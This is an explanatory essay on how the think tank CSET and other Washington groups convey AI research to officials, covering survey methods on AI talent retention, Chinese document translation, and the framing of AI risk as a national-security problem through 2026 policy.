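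Some of its work did deal directly with the funder's concern. Toner led a programme that granted several million dollars in all to outside technical researchers, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). The researchers studied how to make sure that increasingly general AI systems do what their developers intend, and how outsiders could inspect systems that companies keep private. The publications listed in CSET's *Helen Toner* include a five-part introduction to AI safety and a paper on why accidents will do more damage as AI spreads. In July 2023 CSET and Google DeepMind held a workshop on the risks of frontier AI.

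Only one of CSET's five lines of research in 2023 dealt with how AI systems fail and how to test them. The others covered government and military uses of AI, American competitiveness, the workforce, and how countries such as China acquire technology. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Murdick gave the priorities for 2025 as military and cybersecurity uses of AI, the security of AI systems, and the workforce.

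The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A war between the United States and China or an engineered pandemic could kill enough people to qualify. Dafoe's 2018 agenda for the field included wars that AI makes more tempting or harder to control. Someone at CSET who studies how commanders use AI in a crisis, or who briefs officials on dangerous biological research, may be reducing catastrophic risk even if they never describe their work that way.

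But a study of what holds back the American military's use of AI may also help generals adopt a dangerous system sooner, rather than avoid it. Some of CSET's recent work leans towards helping the United States win the technology competition. It called its 2025 spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", and its team on foreign technology warned that China was pursuing AGI by several routes at once and could threaten American leadership in AI. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had complained that officials thought too much about that kind of superiority.

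CSET has no house view, and its researchers may disagree even on the most contested questions. Toner counts this among its strengths. It probably helps CSET with officials of both parties, who have less reason to suspect the center of pushing a cause. But a funder with a cause who gives general support pays for research that contradicts its position as well as the research it hoped for.

CSET is best described as a national-security think tank that was created by a catastrophic-risk funder and has a few people working on catastrophic risk. The foundation had reason to accept this arrangement, because officials are more likely to believe a warning about frontier AI from people who have already given them sound answers about visas and Chinese military contracts. Toner had done such work for more than seven years when the Senate Judiciary Committee called her as a witness in April 2026. This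 approach cost over $100 million, most of it spent on other subjects, and took a long time. In 2025, more than six years after the first grant, Toner was still recruiting someone to work on frontier AI.

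## From academic papers to memos, data briefs and translations

A finding about AI can reach an official as a ten-page conference paper, a 25-page brief, five minutes of testimony or a single sheet of paper. Researchers want to see how the author reached a result, while people in government usually want to know what they can do about it. CSET and other Washington groups therefore write in several forms and often publish the same work in more than one.

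### The main forms

| Product | Main reader | Contents | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | Other researchers | A question, a method, results and their uncertainty | Outside reviewers, who can reject it |
| Long report | Policy staff and analysts | Evidence on one subject, usually with recommendations | Colleagues and invited readers |
| Policy memo | One kind of official | A problem and the actions that official can take | The author's own organization |
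| Data brief | Officials, analysts, journalists | A new dataset or count, with little or no recommendation | Colleagues and invited readers |
| Response to a request for comment | The agency that asked | Answers to the agency's questions | The author's own organization |
| Testimony | A committee or commission | A written statement, then spoken answers | The members, who can question the witness |
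| One-page handout | A staffer, after a meeting | The main point and a request | The author's own organization |
| Draft bill | Legislators and their lawyers | Text that could become law | Congress's drafting lawyers |
| Translated document | People who can't read the original | A foreign text in English, often with notes | An editor who reads both languages |

A memo writer has to recommend one option, while an academic can just list several. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, complained that most research on AI governance doesn't get as far as a recommendation. A typical author might write that the government could require owners of advanced chips to register where the chips are. Green-Lowe would rather she wrote that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time staff to collect annual reports on the location of two particular models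 of chip. She may be wrong about the agency, the number of staff or the timetable, but an official can work out what the proposal would cost and whom to call about it.

A draft bill requires more decisions of this kind. People in government who discussed the model bill with Green-Lowe's group often asked which department would run the proposed new office. The exact wording matters less, because Congress has its own lawyers to put a member's draft into legal form. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes House lawyers overloaded with poor AI-generated text from members, which may take longer to fix than to write afresh.

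A data brief can use the same data as a long report, but it does little more than explain the numbers. CSET also publishes data snapshots, which it describes as "informative descriptions and quick analyses" of its data. Testimony and responses to agencies answer questions set by someone else. A one-page handout has no room to explain a method, and its writer has to assume that the staffer will look at it once, so she puts the request near the top.

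### How CSET makes a count

The data brief is the form most closely associated with CSET. For example, in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) studied why people who earn AI doctorates at American universities stay in the country or leave. Nobody had a list of these people, so the team compiled one from their dissertations and then surveyed the graduates.

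1. The team took the 20 American universities that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked highest for AI in 2018.
2. They searched for dissertations, mostly from 2014 to 2018, that contained any of 100 keywords common in AI research. They then went through the records by hand to remove false matches. This left nearly 3,500 people.
3. They looked through public online profiles for email addresses and found 2,325.
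4. They tried the questionnaire on 150 people, dropped two questions, and sent it to the others in December 2019 and January 2020.
5. They received 254 complete replies, from 11 percent of the people they had emailed and about 7 percent of the original list.

Eighty-three percent of the 254 were working in the United States. Half of those who had left gave family reasons in their own words, and 23 percent mentioned immigration problems. Sixty percent of the non-citizens who had stayed reported significant difficulties with the American immigration system.

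The survey team lost potential respondents at every step, and the losses were not random. Graduates working in China made up 17 percent of those whose addresses the team could not find, but only 1 percent of those whose addresses it found. The survey, which asked about leaving the United States, was therefore least able to reach graduates who had gone to China, the country that most worried Washington. Academics were overrepresented, making up 54 percent of respondents, compared with 34 percent in an earlier CSET count based on graduates' CVs.

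Some of the survey's groups were very small. Only 43 respondents worked abroad, and about 14 of them, a third, called the immigration system an extremely relevant reason for leaving. The usual formula for sampling error gives that share a margin of about 14 percentage points either way, before allowing for the people the survey missed. The brief also reports that 60 percent of non-citizens in the United States had immigration trouble, compared with 12 percent of non-citizens in other countries, but that 12 percent was only three people out of 24.

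CSET's analysts work in much the same way with other records. They have used 6.8 million job postings to study the demand for AI workers in China and mapped the research papers that apply AI to climate change. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 report, draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. For each count, analysts have to decide what qualifies as AI and remove duplicates. The records also have limits that cleaning can't fix. A job posting shows what an employer wanted but not whether it hired anyone, and a request for proposals doesn't prove that the military got the equipment. In a count of investment deals, a small deal weighs as much as a huge one.

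### The same question as a paper, a brief and a memo

Several people at CSET and elsewhere have written about where AI researchers train and settle. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) is the academic version. Remco Zwetsloot was at CSET, and three of his six co-authors were at GovAI in Oxford. The paper appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society, since computer scientists publish at conferences much as other scholars publish in journals.

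The team contacted 3,030 researchers, nearly all chosen because leading machine-learning conferences had accepted their papers, and 524 completed the survey. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the results for something striking. Its charts show 95 percent confidence intervals. Among researchers living outside the United States, 58 percent saw more than a 25 percent chance of moving there within three years. Britain came second with 35 percent. When thinking about moving, 91 percent of respondents considered professional opportunities important, and 47 percent considered ease of immigration important. Of those living in the United States, 69 percent considered visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there.

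Analysts often infer a person's citizenship from the country of their first degree. Zwetsloot and his co-authors warned that this could be wrong for up to 20 percent of people in one earlier sample. The data brief shows how such errors arise. Of its 254 respondents, 112 were born outside the United States, but only 97 took their first degree abroad.

The paper ends by calling on the United States, Britain and Canada to watch how their immigration policies affect researchers, and by offering ideas for further surveys. It does not name any visa rule to change. The data brief goes only slightly further, suggesting that some people who leave might stay if the rules were better and referring readers to other CSET publications for recommendations.

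One of those publications, *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, was a long report from December 2019. CSET collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI doctoral graduates and analysed 43,000 immigration records. About 90 percent of the international graduates had taken a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent had stayed for at least five years. CSET found no sign of a recent decline, although many people thought the country was becoming less able to keep foreign talent.

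The last part of the report would serve almost unchanged as a memo on visas. It recommends writing Optional Practical Training into law. The programme, which faced legal challenges at the time, lets foreign students work for American employers for up to three years after they graduate. The report also proposes a visa for entrepreneurs, faster processing of student visas, and an end to the numerical limits on permanent residence for graduates in fields that need them. A memo to one official would cover fewer of these proposals, because only Congress can write the programme into law, while an agency can work on its own backlog.

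*Suggested evidentiary standards for AI professionals seeking EB-1A status* (2021) is a table for the officers who decide which applicants have "extraordinary ability" and so qualify for a type of green card. An officer could use it immediately, even without knowing anything about computer science. One way to qualify is to win a major international award, and the rules give the Nobel Prize as an example. The table adds the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and venture funding large enough to count as a comparable achievement.

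Researchers also addressed versions of the question for other audiences. In her 2019 testimony, Toner included a chart of where inventors move. She told Wiblin and Harris that it showed a net loss of around 50,000 patent holders for China and a net gain of around 190,000 for the United States. She chose it because it was visually striking, and acknowledged that inventors are not the same as AI researchers. In December 2023, CSET sent the Department of Homeland Security a comment on its proposed changes to the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. In *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness*, an article for general readers, Zwetsloot argued that retention had not fallen. He also explained that nobody knew exactly how many graduates stayed, and suggested extending a government survey of doctoral graduates to people with master's degrees.

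Later evidence has supported the main finding. Axios' *International STEM graduates stick around the US* (2022) describes another CSET brief, which used government survey data on about 178,000 foreign students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015. About 77 percent were still in the country in early 2017, as were 90 percent of those from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, followed a group of leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States and found that only ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. It was less sure that the United States would keep attracting new researchers.

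These percentages are easy to confuse. One is the share of AI graduates who took an American job, another is the share who stayed five years, and a third covers every scientific field over 15 years. A paper or long report can explain the differences, but a handout usually has room for only one number.

### Chinese documents in English

Jeffrey Ding was translating Chinese writing on AI at Oxford before CSET existed. In March 2018, as a researcher at GovAI, he published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of the AI strategy China had announced the previous year. He used Chinese sources to challenge three common beliefs: that the government in Beijing directed everything, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone there discussed the ethics and safety of AI. He also built a rough index of countries' AI potential, on which China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States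 33.

The same year, Ding started *ChinAI*, a newsletter in which he translates Chinese articles on AI and comments on them. He had noticed that Chinese specialists read a great deal of English-language work on AI, while few Americans could read the Chinese work. Zwetsloot and Toner, who wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article against the arms-race idea with him, both joined CSET in 2019. CSET made translation a regular service for people in government.

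Ding can translate whatever interests him, while CSET's *Who We Are* describes a service that translates "significant foreign-language documents on AI" for the center's own researchers, and for outsiders on request. Most of the documents are Chinese, and many are government plans, budgets and regulations. The center's website lists more than 200 items as translations, though these include its own briefs in Hungarian and Russian and a Chinese version of a speech by the American commerce secretary.

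The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, has a similar project called *Interpret: China* and is more explicit about how it chooses documents. CSIS considers who published a document, how widely others cite it, and whether it gives the official line or a new argument that might affect policy. It also considers whether the document was meant as a signal to readers in China or abroad. These questions matter because an American official may not know whether a Chinese text is an order or just one professor's opinion.

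A literal translation often leaves a document's context unclear, so translators add notes. When China's science ministry announced the members of an expert group on AI, CSET added information about each member. *Introducing the Center for Strategic Translation*, a Scholar's Stage blog post about a third translation project, explains why the project's translators introduce every document with an essay on how much authority the text has and what its authors intended. The project also keeps a glossary of political slogans that mean little to an outsider, such as "great changes unseen in a century".

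Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, spent 14 years at the CIA, where his jobs included linguist, analyst and translation manager. CSET usually links to an archived copy of the original so that anyone who reads Chinese can check the English, though most of the intended readers can't. CSET's analysts use the translations in their reports, and journalists and other writers quote them.

*Chokepoints* (2022), a report by CSET's Ben Murphy, shows how a translation can correct a common belief. Many Americans had come to believe that China was close to technological independence. In 2018 the state-run Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published a series of articles on 35 technologies that China still had to import. The articles were public, but according to Murphy they were not available in English until his report came out four years later.

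The articles are good evidence that people in the Chinese system were worried, but weaker evidence of how dependent China was. A newspaper may exaggerate a shortage to win support for domestic research, and some of the gaps could have closed by 2022. The United States could also use a list of what China cannot make for itself to decide which exports to block.

The choice of documents can mislead readers even when every sentence is accurate. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a forthcoming study, compared 335 Chinese texts from the CSIS project with their English versions and attributed the project's slant more to the choice of texts than to their wording. CSET probably has the same problem, since its purpose is to study security and it has reason to pick documents on that subject. An official who reads only military plans will get a different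 picture of China from a subscriber to Ding's newsletter.

A translated rule on its own can also mislead readers about what people do. CSET translated the agreement that Chinese students sign when they accept a government scholarship to study abroad. It requires them to return to China for at least two years. Someone who read only the agreement might expect most Chinese students to return, but CSET's counts show that about nine in ten of those who earn American doctorates in science and engineering stay. Both can be true because only some students have these scholarships.

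### How much time a staffer has

Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. At an ordinary reading speed, a staffer could read 5,000 to 7,500 words in that time, or about one academic paper, and would have no time left for the news. The two-page summary of CSET's data brief takes two or three minutes to read.

The estimate is a guess by someone who wanted funders to pay for more advocacy and less research, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. He did have some experience, since he and a colleague had met more than 50 congressional staffers by the end of 2023, according to *Talking with people who speak to congressional staffers*. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* gives a similar account from another visitor to Congress, who had 50 to 70 such meetings and found the staffers busy but more open-minded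 than expected. That author also warned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so it is hard to tell how well a meeting went.

The average also hides large differences among aides. A committee aide writing an AI bill may spend weeks on the subject, while an aide who handles farming and veterans may never look at it. The figure is probably too low for late 2026, now that the parties openly fight over AI, but it explains why think tanks put so much effort into summaries. It also suggests that a long report is worth writing mainly for the few specialists in its subject, and for the author, who needs to know the answer when one of them calls.

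### Peer review and speed

Academic review takes time that officials often don't have. *Skilled and Mobile* was presented in May 2021, 19 months after its survey ended in October 2019. The data brief came out eight months after its last questionnaires. Neither was available in June 2020, when President Trump suspended the issue of H-1B visas, but the long report with the visa recommendations had been out for six months.

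Peer review lets strangers reject a paper, so authors have a strong reason to deal with objections. At a think tank, the organization that wants to publish a report also decides whether it is good enough. Aiken and colleagues thanked one person for comments on their brief's survey design and three others for comments on the text. CSET's fellows at AI labs could also catch technical errors. Aiken and colleagues included an appendix on their methods, gave the number of respondents under each chart, and offered to share the questionnaire.

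Some mistakes got through anyway, and a hurried official who saw only the summary would miss them. A minor one is that the share of non-citizens whose immigration troubles made them more likely to leave is 77 percent in the summary and 78 percent in the main text. A more serious one concerns plans to stay. According to the summary, 74 percent of the non-citizens working in the United States planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship. In the main text, that figure covers only temporary residents. The figure for permanent residents is 44 percent, and for the two groups together it is about two-thirds. The summary also describes the sample as representative by nationality, but according to the appendix, Chinese graduates were somewhat underrepresented.

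Academic review might have caught these errors, though reviewers miss many, but it could not have raised the survey's response rate. *Skilled and Mobile* had a response rate of 17 percent, which is better than 11 percent but still leaves out most of the intended respondents. The academic version mainly offers a clearer account of its uncertainty.

That uncertainty tends to disappear as other people reuse a number. In *High-Skilled Immigration*, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, based part of its case for easier immigration on CSET's figures. Journalists use CSET's figures too. Think tanks hope their work will spread this way, but any mistakes spread with it, and each new writer has less reason to mention that a percentage came from 43 people.

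The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress shut in 1995, produced some 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Some were quick reactions, and others were deep studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A think tank can also produce both by doing the slow research first and drawing short answers from it, as Toner did when she prepared her testimony from colleagues' drafts. The risk is that it will produce the short answers without doing the research.

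For the visa question, it was worth giving up some precision for speed, because several datasets showed that most graduates stayed and an error of ten percentage points would not have changed the advice. An official deciding whether to restrict a new kind of AI system faces a harder choice, because a wrong answer could do great damage and there may be no second dataset to check it against.

Memos and data briefs also suit subjects with things to count. In 2019 there was nothing to count about AI systems escaping human control, so anyone who wanted to warn officials about it had to fit a long and disputed argument on a page or two.

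## Presenting AI risk as a national-security problem

People could shorten the argument by saying that AI threatened national security. Even an official who knew nothing about machine learning could then see at once why the problem might be her job. But the claim could mean any of four things, which call for different policies.

AI may fail in military use. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flawed software contributes to military accidents, discusses the navigation system of the USS *John S. McCain*, a destroyer whose 2017 collision with a tanker near Singapore killed ten sailors. An accident at sea is one of the likelier ways a war between the United States and China could begin. Computerised early-warning systems caused several nuclear scares during the Cold War. Systems that work as designed can also trigger one another, for instance if two automated defences each classify the other's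 precautions as an attack.

A rival state, by which people in Washington nearly always mean China, may gain the lead in AI. Criminals or terrorists may use AI to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. AI systems may also escape human control, a danger for which defence ministries have little precedent.

A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. Someone who fears losing the lead to China will want American labs to move fast and share nothing with Chinese ones. Someone more worried about accidents or escape may want American labs to slow down and Chinese labs to be careful too, which could mean sharing safety techniques with them. Fear of misuse fits with either position, because the same security measures keep a dangerous model from both terrorists and foreign spies.

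### Danzig on superiority and security

Richard Danzig, whose thinking had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund CSET, worried mainly about accidents. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his report *Technology Roulette* in May 2018. In it, he accepted that the American armed forces had good reasons to want better technology than any opponent, but denied that having it would make the country secure.

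Superiority protects a country by deterring attacks, but it cannot deter accidents, because they are not deliberate. Danzig expected new military technologies to cause many accidents because they are complex, opaque and untried, and they interact with one another. He also expected sabotage and "emergent effects", which appear in a system as a whole but not in any of its parts. His example was the First World War, which he regarded as an emergent result of how countries had adapted to new technology.

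Other countries also soon copy the weapons that the United States invents, and many of these countries spend less on safety. If ten armed forces each ran an independent 1 percent risk every year of a serious accident with the same technology, the chance of at least one accident would be 9.6 percent a year. Halving the United States' own risk would lower the total only to 9.1 percent. These figures are invented, and Danzig thought that nobody could reliably estimate the real ones, but they show why one country can't solve the problem alone.

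He therefore wanted the United States to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties, which he considered the most demanding of his proposals. At home, he wanted the armed forces to shift some of their effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents, and to design systems that recover when something fails. He had little faith in the usual reassurance that a human would stay "in the loop".

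Danzig's subtitle refers to "loss of control", which AI safety researchers often use to mean machines pursuing their own goals. Danzig meant the more ordinary ways institutions lose control of what they build, so military officers who dismissed the idea of superintelligence could still accept his whole argument.

Open Philanthropy endorsed the argument because it thought some of the most important risks of advanced AI were accidents and emergent effects, including arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. The foundation had also paid for outreach about Danzig's report, so its endorsement is not evidence that the argument had gained support on its own.

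The report reached the right people. CNAS launched it at an event with a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from two government agencies that fund advanced research. But Danzig was asking officials to worry about the side effects of pursuing superior technology, and people in defence had reasons to trust it. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States developed precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft to make up for the Soviet army's greater numbers. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how well these worked in 1991, when a 100-hour ground war drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

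### The case for the framing

Researchers who presented AI risk as a national-security problem already had an audience. Congress had created a commission on AI and national security, and another commission had been monitoring risks in trade with China since about the time China joined the World Trade Organization. The Defense Department receives roughly half of the money Congress appropriates each year, and it already tests equipment before buying it. If safety researchers could get AI included in that testing, they would not need a new law or agency.

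The subject also appealed to both parties. In 2019 Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced a bill to increase federal funding of AI research. According to Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019), they cited China's use of AI against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. The bill shows bipartisan support for spending more on AI, but it is little evidence of support for making AI safer.

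A better argument is that a government acting out of self-interest may protect everyone. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) gives the example of a state that fears a biological attack on its own citizens. That state might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and people in other countries would be safer too. A rule that forced American labs to guard their most advanced models against Chinese theft would also keep those models from terrorists. States closed their biological weapons programmes because they thought it was in their own interest, and only later negotiated a treaty against such weapons. On this view, a national policy can be a first step towards an international one.

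Presenting AI risk as a national-security problem works well for misuse, where every government has the same enemy, but badly when governments see each other as the enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Sears, who studied past attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity and concluded that they had failed mainly because the great powers put their own power and security first. A state that believed its rival was about to build a decisive AI system might even bomb the rival's data centres.

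### What calling something a security threat does

Securitization theory explains how a subject becomes a security issue. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They asked what happens when someone in authority calls a thing a threat to survival, and left aside whether it is one. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, notes that road accidents kill many more people every year than terrorism does, but governments have treated only terrorism as a reason for mass surveillance and war.

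Securitization begins when a speaker, usually a powerful one, declares that something with a recognised claim to survive faces what theorists call an "existential threat", a broader term than the "existential risk" that AI researchers discuss. The thing threatened is most often the state, but it may be an economy, a species or humanity. The speaker then asks for measures that normal politics would not permit, such as secrecy or the suspension of rights. The declaration and the request together make a "securitizing move", which succeeds if the audience that matters, whether the public or other members of the elite, accepts both the danger and the need for exceptional measures.

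Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* had already explained why a reformer should hesitate to make such a move. Wæver observed that the word "security" implies a threat and a defence, and gives the state a leading part in dealing with the threat. A state that names a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary, and its leaders decide what those are. Anyone who uses this language to press unwanted change on those leaders faces an opponent who can change the rules at any time.

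An AI adviser may convince officials of the danger and then have no say over the remedy. She might want careful testing and get a crash programme instead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention possible measures ranging from export controls to mass surveillance of anyone who might be developing a destructive technology.

Some critics of the theory reply that certain problems deserve emergency treatment, as they have argued for climate change, where normal politics has been slow. Someone who believes that AI could kill most people within a decade can make the same argument, and it would be odd to answer that AI should wait behind routine policy issues.

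Much of what AI safety researchers wanted, though, did not require treating AI as an emergency. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, and governments routinely require similar reports from drug companies and aircraft makers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore distinguish between describing something as a threat, which involves identifying an enemy and calling for urgent action, and describing it as a risk, which leads to precautions and ordinary regulation. They prefer to describe AI as a risk because that approach can last longer and leaves more room for cooperation.

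They also studied how American institutions talked about AI, marking passages in 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press with 30 labels such as "adversary" and "regulation". In Biden's order, "regulation" made up 20.3 percent of the labels and "militarization" 1.6 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included CSET's Matheny, "regulation" made up 3.3 percent and "militarization" 10.7 percent. The report referred to China 696 times.

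The sample is small, and a commission on national security would almost inevitably cover military subjects. The labels also don't show how any text affected what officials did. Still, the difference is what one would expect if institutions described AI in terms of the work they already did. A researcher who took an AI safety problem to a defence body could expect the body to recast it as a problem about an adversary.

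### Talk of an arms race

The most familiar way to present AI as a security problem is to say that the United States and China are in an arms race. Paul Scharre, who hosted the launch of Danzig's report, rejected the phrase in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), arguing that countries were spending far too little on military AI to justify it. He expected the larger advantages to come from civilian uses that raise productivity, because economic growth compounds.

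His point about spending concerned armed forces in 2021. Governments have since come to care greatly about who has the best general-purpose models, most of which private companies build. The description may fit better now than it did then, but it is still a poor guide to policy if the main benefits come from using AI widely and well.

Critics also worry that talk of an AI race can bring one about. This is a form of what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. One country builds up its defences, a second cannot tell whether the first means to attack, and both end up less safe. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the risks of describing AI development as a race, including pressure to cut corners on safety.

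AI may be especially prone to the problem because outsiders find it hard to check what a country has. A nuclear test is hard to miss, but when a general boasts about his targeting software, the other side has to decide whether to believe him. In her 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Helen Toner said it was a military's job to be paranoid about this, and that the United States had previously underestimated how fast China could develop new capabilities. But she also thought machine learning was too brittle for the battlefield and talk of an arms race was premature.

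### The charge of safety co-option

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, accused AI labs and safety organisations of making the military less safe. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, starts from the history of nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped create the modern analysis of technological risk during a real arms race. He thought society should decide how much risk to accept, and engineers should then show whether a machine met that standard. For nuclear power, he suggested a ceiling of 100 deaths a year per million people.

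Engineers still set limits on how often a protective system may fail. The strictest of four levels in common use allows at most one failure in 10,000 times the system is needed, and the loosest allows one in ten. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets its standard in a particular setting.

Nobody has set a limit on acceptable risk for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups have decided for themselves how much risk to accept, and that the supposed race with China has pushed them to accept more. If delay might mean losing to China, almost any accident rate can seem acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West call the accompanying change in vocabulary "safety revisionism". Labs write safety cases about whether a model might cause a catastrophe, without saying how likely one is or where the model will be used. A defence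 official who knows the older meaning of "safety case" may take such a document as proof that the system is fit for service. The armed forces could then end up with unreliable software that China can exploit.

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and called for reliable power plants instead. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable because engineers took safety seriously. They blame AI researchers for attaching the word "safety" to speculation about what machines might intend, which made it easier for a politician to dismiss.

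Khlaaf and Myers West's account of the vocabulary is convincing, but they group together people who disagreed. Danzig and Open Philanthropy had argued that the pursuit of superiority would cause accidents, and Toner had argued against the arms-race comparison. The charge fits the labs better. The articles they cite for the race argument include "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage", a January 2025 piece in *The Wall Street Journal* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a national-security official in Trump's first term. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on AI in 2017, so the two groups were not entirely separate.

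Khlaaf and Myers West offer less evidence that weaker language led the military to accept weaker systems. Their main American case is Task Force Lima, a Defense Department group that was meant to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This may show that the Pentagon was impatient for results, which it could have been without the influence of AI safety researchers. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat tests of what a model might be able to do as largely speculative. That view has dated quickly. Anthropic's Mythos model caused concern in Washington and Brussels after its launch in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

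### Toner's advice to the China commission

In June 2019, Toner argued before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission against trying to keep AI inside American borders, the policy that the national-security framing seemed to invite. In her interview a few weeks later, she suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any proposal to see whether it still made sense. A law to keep AI from China seems to fail that test, because a law to keep advanced statistics from China is hard to imagine.

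She expected an attempt at containment to harm the United States. Under American rules, letting a foreign scientist work on a controlled technology in an American laboratory can count as exporting it. Rocket engineers accept such limits because they know they are building missiles, but machine-learning researchers did not think of themselves as working on weapons. She thought the best of them would leave for Canada, Britain or their home countries.

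Several commissioners asked about AI and the repression in Xinjiang. Toner answered that the repression was caused by the Chinese government's willingness to carry it out, and that any American response should condemn or punish that conduct, in which technology played only a small part. She also warned against envying the Chinese system, since the United States was "not going to be able to out-China China".

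The framing got her a public hearing in a Senate committee room, but she had to argue in terms of which country would win. CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI* lists immigration reform and standard setting among her recommendations for making the United States more competitive. Containment was a mistake, on this argument, because it would end the United States' lead. An official who accepted this reasoning would not object to a restriction that preserved the lead, and from 2022 the government thought export controls on chips were such a restriction.

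Toner's advice was right about ideas, which researchers published freely, but applied less well to other parts of the technology. She said herself that a single trained model or an important dataset might be worth protecting, as intelligence agencies protect their hacking tools. By 2024 a few companies owned the most capable models, which were expensive to train, and kept them private. These models were more like an object that could be locked up than anything in the field in 2019.

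In its 2024 report, the same commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence. The original Manhattan Project built a single weapon in secret before the enemy could, which is close to the view of AI that Toner had tried to correct. The commission plainly did not share Danzig's doubts about superiority, though its membership changes and one hearing could not be expected to settle its views for five years.

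### Which concerns reached official policy

Competition is the easiest of the four concerns to find in the official texts of 2025 and 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office and released his AI Action Plan in July 2025. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a striking turn from caution to deregulation and rapid adoption, along with "constant vigilance" against foreign adversaries who might exploit American technology. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, wrote in May 2026 that winning the race meant clearing "bureaucratic hurdles", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

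The government used the security threat partly as a reason to impose fewer rules on companies. Securitization theory would not quite predict this, because its theorists expected a security threat to give the state exceptional powers.

Officials' approach to misuse was much closer to what safety researchers had wanted. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would look for cybersecurity risks, misuse and wider dangers to national security. The center had been called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and it still tested models after the name changed.

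An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's release. PPC Land observed that this closely resembled the mandatory arrangement Trump had abolished less than a year and a half earlier. The order also directed agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of military and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In 2019, Toner expected AI to matter to security first in hacking, because a learning system can practise on software and get quick feedback on whether it has succeeded.

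The return of model review is the best evidence that presenting AI risk as a national-security problem works. A president who had little patience for AI safety accepted much of the earlier procedure when its stated purpose was security. However, review is now voluntary, so a company that submits one model can presumably decline to submit the next.

Danzig's concern with military accidents also influenced policy. A national-security memorandum of June 2026 requires AI systems in the field to be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum also directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Whether the safety requirement restrains adoption depends on how long the Pentagon is prepared to delay a system that fails its tests.

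The idea that AI might escape human control is much harder to find. In a memorandum about military software, "controllable" may mean only that an operator can switch the software off. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Bostrom had made the word famous with a book about machines that people might be unable to control. The vice president marked the occasion by praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

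## Avoiding talk of human extinction

Before 2023, the people who raised AI risk with officials in Washington seldom told them that AI might kill everyone, although some of them believed it. They talked about accidents, misuse and China instead. Several insiders have since said this restraint was deliberate, but most of these insiders disapproved of it and were relying on memory.

### The evidence for the practice

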